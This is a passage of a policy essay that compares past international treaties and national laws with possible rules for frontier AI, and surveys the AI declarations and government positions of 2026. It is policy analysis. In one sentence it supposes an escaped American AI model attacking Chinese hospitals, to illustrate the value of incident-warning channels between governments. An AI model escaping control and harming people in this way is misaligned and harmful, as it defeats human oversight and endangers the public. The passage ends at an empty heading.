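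Powerful members are even harder to deal with. Britain accuses Russia of killing people with nerve agents and toxins and of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, as weapons in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Russia denies this. OPCW laboratories found tear gas in samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected, but the organisation has not formally identified who used it. In November 2026 Britain asked members to support an independent OPCW investigation to identify who was responsible, according to Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The OPCW's staff cannot begin one on their own initiative.

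All these failures involve governments that wanted the weapons themselves. Ordinary chemical companies are easier to regulate through the convention because they make money from plastics and medicines and have little interest in selling sarin. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the requirements for most companies are quite shallow: paperwork, occasional visits and some lost trade. Where companies have supplied suspicious buyers, national authorities have had to act. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian firms of sending chemicals to Syria without export licences. One of the chemicals, isopropanol, can help to make sarin but is not on the convention's lists. The prosecutors relied on stricter EU export rules.

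### Would either model work for AI?

Frontier AI has about as few leading producers as the CFC industry had, which would make a treaty easier to enforce if the United States and China both joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can also cover thousands of plants, as long as its requirements do little harm to their business.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules would be hard to copy if the two home states stayed out. Those rules put pressure on outsiders because the members included the largest producers and buyers of CFCs, so a country that didn't join risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. A group of market states could refuse to buy models from non-members, but it could not cut off an American developer's supply of American-designed chips.

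Whether AI developers would have substitutes to sell under a treaty depends on what it demands. A developer that must test a model can usually still sell it. A developer that must remove a dangerous ability no customer needs, such as designing nerve agents, loses little, much like a plastics company that must not make sarin. But a rule that limited the general ability of new models would threaten the main product of a company like Anthropic. Under the Montreal Protocol, DuPont gave up 2% of its revenue and had replacements to sell. No developer can yet offer a safer model that does everything a more capable one does, so such a limit would need much stronger enforcement than the Protocol had.

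AI is also harder to observe. Scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 from hundreds of kilometres away because the gas had escaped into the air. A large data centre is easy to find, but no one can tell from its buildings and power lines which model is running inside or what that model can do. Inspectors would need access, as they do at chemical plants, but AI developers would have more reason to resist than chemical companies, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself. Confidentiality rules would have to prevent theft as well as leaks.

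Copying also makes late enforcement less useful. When Chinese officials shut down the illegal CFC-11 producers, emissions fell within about a year, but punishing a developer that had released a dangerous model's weights would not remove the copies already made.

The two treaties have kept up with technology at very different speeds. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals 22 years after it took effect, in 2019, when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents used in a 2018 attack in England. The convention bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, listed or not, but routine inspections depend on the lists. The OPCW's director-general warned in 2025 that new technology threatens the inspection system by making fentanyl and similar drugs easier to produce.

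An AI treaty could use the same combination of a general ban and detailed lists. Governments would ratify broad duties once, and members or an expert body would update the tests and thresholds by vote, as members of the Montreal Protocol do with their schedules. Even that might be too slow, because an adjustment to the protocol binds members only six months after they receive notice, and the best Chinese models trail the American ones by about six months.

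## When has one country's law become an international rule?

Some international rules began as one country's law. The United States acted alone against foreign bribery, single-hulled oil tankers and secret bank accounts, and common rules followed each time. The EU acted alone when it charged foreign airlines for their carbon emissions, but backed down within a year. Supporters of national AI laws hope other governments will follow the first to act, and these cases help show when that happens.

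### How the bribery law became a treaty

In the mid-1970s, US investigators found that hundreds of American companies had made secret payments abroad, many to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. The law covers American companies and foreign companies whose shares trade on an American exchange.

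No other country had a law like the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). Brewster (2017) explains in *Enforcing the FCPA* that countries such as Germany and Britain let their companies bribe officials abroad and even deduct the bribes from their taxes. American companies complained that the law put them at a disadvantage. Successive US governments kept the law but rarely enforced it, bringing only 40 cases in its first twenty years. The ten largest fines in that period averaged less than $10 million.

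Congress responded to the complaints in 1988 by telling the president to negotiate similar rules with the other members of the OECD, rather than by repealing the law. A few large companies, including General Electric and Boeing, wanted stricter enforcement at home and abroad. In 1997 all 29 OECD members and five other countries signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires them to make foreign bribery a crime.

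American prosecutors then became much more active. Brewster counts 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, and the ten largest fines averaged $484 million. Seven of those ten were against foreign companies, including the manufacturers Siemens of Germany ($800 million) and Alstom of France ($772 million).

Brewster argues that the treaty made this possible. Prosecutors could now pursue American companies without handing contracts to foreign rivals, because they could pursue those rivals too. Other governments had accepted that foreign bribery was a crime, so they stopped obstructing American cases and began to share evidence. The timing fits this account, but Congress also gave prosecutors new powers against corporate fraud in 2002, which Brewster accepts probably contributed to the later surge.

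The United States wanted a treaty because its own companies were the only ones under the ban. It did not win the treaty by punishing foreign companies, since most of that punishment came afterwards.

### Did American cases make other governments act?

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention depends on each member prosecuting its own companies, which governments are reluctant to do. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) asked whether American cases against foreign companies pushed those companies' home governments to enforce their own bribery laws. Germany and Britain, for example, began doing so only after American authorities opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace.

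Kaczmarek and Newman followed the convention's original OECD members from 1998 to 2008 and recorded when each first enforced its law. Countries that had experienced an American case were about twenty times more likely to begin enforcing their laws. They suggest that such a case warns other companies in the country, helps prosecutors get more resources, and gives opposition parties something to attack.

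Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the test with official OECD data up to 2018. They also looked at whether countries kept enforcing after their first case, and added a measure of each country's exports to corrupt countries. A country that exports a lot to corrupt countries probably has more bribery for both its own prosecutors and American ones to find, so both might bring more cases without either influencing the other.

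| Version of the test | Change in the odds of a first enforcement after an American case | Change in the odds of later enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, data to 2008 | 21 times higher | Not tested |
| Acorn and Allen, data to 2018 | 4.5 times higher | Not tested |
| Counting repeated enforcement | 2.9 times higher | 1.8 times higher, but could be chance |
| Also counting exports to corrupt countries | 1.6 times higher, but could be chance | 1.2 times higher, but could be chance |

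The twentyfold figure now looks far too high. But Acorn and Allen had only 29 countries to study, so their estimates are imprecise. In the last version of the test, the data are consistent with anything from an American case halving the odds of a first enforcement to more than quadrupling them. American prosecutions may still have encouraged some governments to start enforcing, but there is little evidence that they encouraged governments to continue.

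### Did companies pay fewer bribes?

Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, studied companies instead of governments, using surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam. Companies from Japan and South Korea, which belong to the convention, compete there with companies from Taiwan, Singapore and China, which do not.

Few managers will admit to bribery, so the survey hid the question in a list. Half the companies saw three innocent things a company might do to get a business licence, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed up the process. Each company reported only how many of the things it had done. The average was 1.629 for the short list and 1.882 for the long one. The difference, 0.253, means about 25% of companies had paid a bribe.

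Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that entered Vietnam before and after 2010, when the OECD began tougher reviews of whether members were enforcing their laws. Before 2010, 30% of companies from member countries paid bribes to register, compared with 21% of the others. Afterwards, the share fell by eight percentage points among members' companies and rose to nearly 27% among the others.

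After adjusting for differences such as industry and size, the researchers found that bribery by companies from outside the convention had risen by 14.4 points. The change for members' companies was 19.3 points lower, so their own bribery fell by only about 5 points. Most of the measured benefit is therefore an avoided increase. This assumes that members' companies would otherwise have bribed more, as their competitors did. That is plausible, because Vietnam had joined the World Trade Organization in 2007 and foreign companies had more to gain there, but nobody can observe it directly.

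The effect of enforcement at home is less clear. Relative to companies from countries outside the convention, the change was 22.5 points for companies whose home governments had recently investigated or punished foreign bribery. It was 13.9 points for companies whose governments had not, and that estimate could be due to chance. Yet Japanese and South Korean companies improved by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, although Japan and South Korea did little to enforce their laws. Jensen and Malesky think these companies feared for their reputations, since the OECD's reports describe individual cases in detail.

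The survey also could not detect bribes that a law firm paid on a company's behalf, because it listed hiring a law firm as an innocent activity. Some companies may have changed how they paid bribes instead of stopping. The results for bribes to win government contracts were too unstable to support a conclusion.

After the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, bribery fell among companies from member countries but rose among companies from other countries, which Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call "regulatory leakage". According to the Duke Center for International Development, the rise was large enough to cancel out the fall. Something similar could happen in AI if American developers refused to sell a dangerous capability and their customers bought it from a Chinese developer instead.

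### The American pause

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the FCPA, saying that the law harmed "American economic competitiveness" (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*). American companies had made the same complaint before the treaty existed.

The Justice Department ended the pause in June 2025 with new guidelines. McBride writes in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that prosecutors must now prioritize cases involving drug cartels, national security, serious misconduct or harm to identifiable American companies. The priority on harm to American companies could turn the law into a weapon against their foreign rivals.

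The department brought seven cases in 2025, only two of them against companies, and the financial markets regulator brought none. This was the lowest total since the law firm WilmerHale began counting in 2010, according to its *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026). By July 2026 the department had listed one corporate case for the year, in which Scoular, an American agricultural company, agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials. The department has also asked courts to dismiss some prominent older prosecutions, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

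Enforcement has continued. A former sales manager pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America. In November the Justice Department announced its first case under a separate law against foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). But in *A Year Later* (2026), Nephew argues that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and leadership. The United States also left a European anti-corruption watchdog in September 2026, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

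Other members of the convention can carry on without the United States, but many have never done much to enforce it. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026) reports that members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024. Sixteen of the 46 members had reported no penalties of any kind. Before the American pause, new criminal sanctions against individuals had slowed from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024.

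Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running foreign bribery investigations as recently as October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). Countries also worked together to resolve 31 cases between December 2008 and March 2026, according to anticor.world's (2026) summary of an OECD report. If foreign bribery were still a crime only under American law, the 2025 order would have suspended almost all enforcement worldwide.

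### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. It required new tankers to have double hulls, with a second layer of steel that can hold the oil if a collision breaks the first, and it phased out older tankers by 2015.

The law applied to foreign tankers that used American ports. The United States was the world's largest oil importer, so a new tanker that could not go there would be harder to hire out or sell. Other coastal countries had reason to want the same rule, because owners might send them the old tankers barred from American ports.

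In March 1992 the members of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, agreed to require double hulls or an equivalent design on new tankers. MARPOL amendments of this kind take effect without ratification by each government unless enough members object, and this one entered into force in July 1993. The United States refused to accept the rules because they allowed an alternative to the double hull. It kept its own stricter law, but most shipowners could satisfy both by building double hulls.

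The EU later used similar pressure. The tanker Erika broke up off France in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002. After each disaster the EU proposed or passed a faster ban on single-hulled tankers, and MARPOL's members then brought their own deadlines forward.

A ship's flag state, the country where the owner has registered it, certifies that it meets MARPOL's rules. Many owners choose a flag state far from where they do business, so the treaty also relies on inspectors in the ports the ship visits. They check its certificate, can examine the ship if something looks wrong, and can detain it until the owner fixes the problem. Ports must treat ships from non-member states no more favourably than those from members, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in a country that has rejected the treaty.

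This system works partly because the ship has to come to the inspector, who can see whether it has a second hull. Inspectors in a country where an AI model is offered cannot see how the developer trained it.

### Bank accounts

In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide money from their tax authorities and agreed to pay $780 million. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires banks worldwide to report American taxpayers' accounts.

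If a bank refuses to cooperate, anyone paying it American interest or dividends must withhold 30% and send it to the US Treasury. A bank owed $10 million in interest by an American company would then receive $7 million. This penalty is easy to collect because the money is withheld before it leaves the country, so the Treasury does not have to pursue it abroad, unlike the European regulators that fined Clearview AI.

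Many banks could not comply at first because their own countries' privacy or secrecy laws barred them from sending customers' details to a foreign government. Their governments solved this by signing agreements with the United States. Under the most common type, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the information to the United States.

Once governments had built this system, they wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD approved the Common Reporting Standard, which it based largely on the FATCA agreements. Tax authorities began exchanging data under it in 2017, and more than 100 countries and territories now take part.

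The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard, the international system for sharing bank account information that grew out of its own FATCA law. It relies instead on its FATCA agreements, and usually gives other governments less information than it receives. For example, it does not normally report the balance of a foreigner's account. A Brazilian who wants to hide money from the tax authorities may now find it easier to do so in Miami than in Zurich. The United States had enough power to start the system and to stay out of the part that would have bound its own banks.

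### Airline emissions

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to or from its airports. On a flight from San Francisco to Frankfurt, the requirement covered emissions over the United States and the Atlantic. American airlines had challenged the law, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011.

Other governments resisted anyway. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker, said China was holding up orders for its planes. The US Congress passed its blocking statute in November 2012. By then Airbus and several large European airlines had asked their own governments to find a compromise, even though the airlines' foreign competitors had to buy permits too.

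The European Commission announced in November 2012 that it would suspend the charge for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a global scheme. EU legislators have extended this exemption several times. The latest known extension, in a 2023 law, runs to the end of 2026.

The agency adopted its scheme, called CORSIA, in 2016. Airlines must buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but only for emissions above a baseline, which is now 85% of the 2019 level. If the industry emitted as much as it did in 2019, it would have to buy credits for at most 15% of its emissions, whereas the original EU law applied to all the emissions of a covered flight. Participation is also voluntary for countries until 2027. The EU's law probably helped bring about a global agreement, but the agreement is much weaker than the law it replaced.

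### Digital taxes and supply chains

France's tax on digital services, which led the United States to threaten tariffs, was also meant to put pressure on international talks. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to tax part of the profits of about a hundred very large companies in the countries where their customers were. In return, countries would give up their separate digital taxes.

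The 2023 draft treaty gave the United States an effective veto. It divided 999 points among countries according to how many of the affected companies were headquartered in each, and it could enter into force only after members with at least 600 points had ratified it. The United States had 486, leaving 513 for all other countries combined. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the 2021 deal had no force in the United States, and the treaty stalled. Canada dropped its own digital tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

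The other half of the 2021 deal, a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, did become law in dozens of countries. But in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American groups from its main cross-border charges.

The EU's corporate due-diligence directive had problems before any company had to comply with it. The 2024 version required large companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains. It covered foreign companies with more than €450 million in yearly sales in the EU.

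The United States objected, and in August 2025 the EU promised to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. Qatar threatened to stop selling gas to Europe. Many European companies complained about the cost, and the leaders of France and Germany called on the EU to abolish the directive.

The EU weakened its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2026. The law now covers foreign companies only if they have more than €1.5 billion in EU sales, and European companies only if they also have more than 5,000 employees. Legislators also removed the common rules on when victims can sue and postponed the law's start to July 2029. Foreign pressure may have contributed to these changes, but there was so much opposition within the EU that it might have made many of them anyway.

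### Comparing the cases

| Law | What foreign companies needed from the lawmaker | How their home states reacted | Burden on the lawmaker's own companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on foreign bribery, 1977 | Access to American investors | Refused similar laws for twenty years, then accepted them | Heavy, since foreign rivals could still bribe | OECD convention, unevenly enforced |
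| US double-hull rule, 1990 | Access to American ports | Agreed to a similar rule | Similar to that on foreign tankers using American ports | MARPOL rule, enforced in ports |
| US law on bank accounts, 2010 | American interest and dividends | Cooperated, then wanted the same data | Light, since foreign banks did most of the reporting | Common standard without the United States |
| EU charge on airlines, 2012 | Access to European airports | China and the United States resisted | Similar to that on foreign airlines on the same routes | Suspended; weaker global scheme |
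| Digital taxes, from 2019 | Local users and advertisers | United States threatened tariffs | Light, since most of the largest taxpayers were American | Treaty stalled; Canada dropped its tax |
| EU due-diligence directive, 2024 | Access to European customers | United States objected | Heavy | Cut back before it applied |

Market power was not enough to turn a national law into an international rule. In all six cases, foreign companies needed something from the lawmaker, but only three of the laws led to a common rule of similar strength. The reactions of the companies' home governments fit the outcomes better. Common rules followed when those governments came to want the same thing, such as clean coasts or information about tax evaders, and laws stalled or were cut back when powerful governments defended their companies.

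When a law places a heavy burden on domestic companies, they may push for international rules that bind their competitors too, or they may lobby to weaken the law at home. American companies could not get rid of the bribery law, so some supported a treaty that would bind their rivals. European companies had a realistic chance of weakening the due-diligence directive, so they lobbied for that instead.

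The pattern may instead show only that American support is decisive, since the United States made all three laws that led to strong common rules and opposed all three that did not. The EU's success in speeding up the ban on single-hulled tankers suggests that others can lead too, but by then the United States already had a strict law of its own.

These six cases are also not a random sample. They are well known because they caused a treaty or a serious dispute, and they leave out laws that spread quietly or that nobody copied. Comparing them can suggest what helps a national law spread, but not how often national laws spread.

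An EU law on AI resembles the airline charge, because the American government is likely to defend its developers as it defended its airlines. An American law requiring American developers to pass independent tests would be closer to the bribery ban. Developers would complain about Chinese competitors, and some might ask for a treaty. But the bribery treaty took twenty years, and American developers with close Chinese rivals would probably ask Congress to repeal the law much sooner.

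## What have governments agreed on frontier AI, and what do they refuse?

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, whereas with bribery they first waited for a national law to spread. But the treaty was still not in force in September 2026, and it covers little of what frontier developers do. The declarations and pledges on frontier AI that followed that autumn are all voluntary.

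### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the negotiations.

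Suppose Norway ratifies the Council of Europe's AI convention, and a Norwegian welfare office uses AI to turn down a disability claim. Norway would have to ensure that the claimant could learn enough about the system to challenge the decision, and could complain to an authority. Someone would also have to assess the system's risks to human rights repeatedly and act on the results. According to the Council's summary, people must also know when they are dealing with AI, and governments can ban some uses.

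These duties mostly cover how organisations' use of AI affects people. No article requires anyone to test whether a new model can break into computers or to warn other governments when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

The convention also lets governments decide how to treat private companies. Under Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024), the rules apply to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the rules directly or take "other measures" that address the same risks. This was a compromise with governments, including the United States, that had wanted to leave private companies out. If the United States ratified the convention, it could argue that its existing consumer protection and discrimination laws were enough, and OpenAI would have no new duties.

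The convention exempts national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development are also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that a Californian laboratory keeps for its own engineers would therefore usually fall outside the convention. Members' representatives will meet to review progress and make recommendations, but they cannot fine a government or a company.

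The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), and in September it was still the only party. The EU is not a member of the Council, and its member countries have not signed separately, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from signatories outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified in early December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

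The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Hard law binds states, and expressive law works mainly by declaring what a society values. The label fits a treaty that is binding in form but has no penalties and leaves each government so much choice. The convention can still have some effect. For example, a Norwegian judge might cite it when interpreting a vague national law. But it gives a frontier developer little reason to delay or change a model.

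### What leaders and companies signed in 2026

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | No |
| White House accord | 29 September | President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups | No |
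| Manchester Compact | Proposed on 30 November for the 2027 G20 | Nobody yet | G20 declarations are not legally binding |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December | Participants from technology companies, government and universities | No |

The leaders who endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, called for mandatory testing before release but did not promise to require it. They listed such testing among the safety measures that companies should develop, and asked governments only to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

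They also suggested that a new UN institution could bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds". If a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, for example, governments would meet to decide what to do. The leaders did not propose any thresholds or a date for starting negotiations. None of their countries has a developer near the top of the November ranking.

Eight days later, six American companies signed the White House accord. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and an independent board committee would receive the results.

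The companies agreed to have an auditor assess whether their controls are "operating as intended", not whether a model is safe to release. Each company would choose its own auditor, and a company with weak controls could pass as long as those controls worked as designed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn their promises into law one day. Until then, American consumer law might give the promises a little force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about what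 it does. A company could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing its promise.

The Paris Call brought governments and developers together at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting the models down. Together with governments and researchers, they also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public collection. This would let a Kenyan regulator, for example, compare two models without testing either.

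Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This could matter more than the promises about testing, because American courts enforce many foreign compensation awards but not foreign fines. But governments would first have to pass the laws, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such statements have not worked before and never will without regulators to follow them up.

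Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, according to a Canadian government statement reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Global News also lists Japan as a signatory. Companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, which promised outside scrutiny but created no obligations to foreign governments, so scrutiny was probably not their only objection to the Paris Call.

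The Dumfries House Principles are the least like law. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and further confidential discussions produced ten principles. One is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are so general that it would be hard to show a company had broken one.

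### Why the United States refuses a global regulator

The American government set out its position on 23 September 2026, at a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme of control", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.)

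Kratsios said the United States sees no need for new global structures because it leads the field and, in his view, has already acted to keep development safe. He also argued that elected representatives should make the rules for their own people, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people."

The argument about elected representatives is serious, since voters in any country would find it hard to remove an international regulator. But if every country should regulate for its own people, Australia may require a test before Australians use an American model. The same administration has opened a trade investigation in response to European rules on technology companies, so a government that followed Kratsios's advice could face tariffs for doing so.

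Another, simpler explanation for the refusal is that limits on the most capable models would fall first on the country that has them. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026).

American policy has changed a great deal in three years. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration was also voluntary, but it showed that the two home states could sign the same document. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit.

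The American position matters especially at the Security Council, which can bind every UN member without a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every government to license frontier developers, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. Russia's representative also said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

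The United States is open to some cooperation. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. This could help an Australian agency learn how to test a model, but it would not give the agency a right to access one.

### What China proposes

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, took almost the opposite position at the same meeting. He called for a global, consensus-based governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency plans. He said that technology companies should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

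For several years China has wanted the UN to play the main role. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Its stated reasons are mostly about access. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of protecting their lead through monopoly, and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. This appeals to governments that have no developers of their own and fear losing access to American models. They have good reason to worry, because the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable.

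China's position also serves its interests. Its companies trail the American ones, so a shared limit on the most capable models would restrain them first. A system based on consensus would let China block any rule it disliked. Fu also asked other countries to promote open-source models, which benefit China because many of the best ones are Chinese.

Supporting global governance is also easier than accepting inspections. The standards and emergency plans that Fu described would not by themselves let foreigners inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. China did not endorse the September call, although the leaders who wrote it, like China, wanted a UN institution. One possible reason is that they also asked for verification and outside evaluators with real access to models.

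The American and Chinese presidents have also discussed AI directly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, the day after the Security Council meeting, and said the two countries would hold important discussions on AI. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control.

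A channel for warning each other about AI incidents suits talks like these because neither government would have to restrict its own companies. If an escaped American model attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing would urgently need to know whether the attack was deliberate, and a quick, believable explanation could prevent a dangerous response. But the channel would not by itself place any duty on OpenAI or DeepSeek.

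Other countries find it hard to work with both the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, invited the heads of frontier developers to its June summit, while all 193 UN members were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The G7 includes the United States but not China. The UN meeting was open to both, but it was a forum for discussion with no power to make rules.

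### Countries that want both rules and access

The EU already has binding rules of its own, so its main gain from an agreement would be less risk of American retaliation. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the September call, and France's foreign minister urged governments to write common rules within the UN.

European leaders also want Washington to allow them access to American models. In June, Macron called the American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models "strictly nationalist" and pressed Trump to share the most advanced AI with allies, according to Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also wanted democracies to regulate AI together, but asking for access to a model weakens any threat to keep it out.

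Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI. But when reporters asked whether Canada was taking the lead internationally, its AI minister pointed instead to planned Canadian rules on chatbots and to $150 million for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Canada is also investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer, so any duties it negotiates for developers could affect a company it funds.

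Japan has stressed technical cooperation. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That position would suit a network of national testing institutes that share methods, but it is far from support for a single set of binding rules.

Britain has chosen to seek international principles before passing its own AI law. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to propose a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that the international agreement should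 come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

One argument for this order is that Britain is a medium-sized market, so a developer might delay a product there to avoid rules that no other country has. The G20 also includes the United States and China, unlike the group that signed the September call. But G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, so either country could weaken the text. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. A compact adopted that way would leave out the home country of the leading developers.

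Waiting also leaves Britain relying on Google DeepMind to volunteer tests of its models. A statute would let Britain require those tests and would give other governments a definite example to copy.

### What the developers ask for

The heads of the three leading American developers all want some kind of regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published proposals within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the proposals remarkably similar.

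At the G7 summit in June, Altman asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he went further at the Security Council, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. This would be a demanding legal rule, because a developer would have to produce its evidence before it started training.

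Amodei preferred to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and also wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier models and verify what others were doing. The ban would be much easier to agree on than verification, because most states have already promised not to make biological weapons.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, have also asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if necessary, though they did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that they disagree about the details. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the arrangements voluntarily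 before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks it is better to have a plan than to panic in a crisis.

AI companies have good commercial reasons to support international rules. One accepted test would be cheaper than twenty national ones, and a treaty could bind their Chinese competitors. The companies' concern about safety may still be sincere, but these commercial reasons suggest which rules they would accept. They are likely to support common tests, incident reports and a ban on biological weapons, but the texts they signed in 2026 gave no government the power to stop a profitable model.

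### How near is a binding code?

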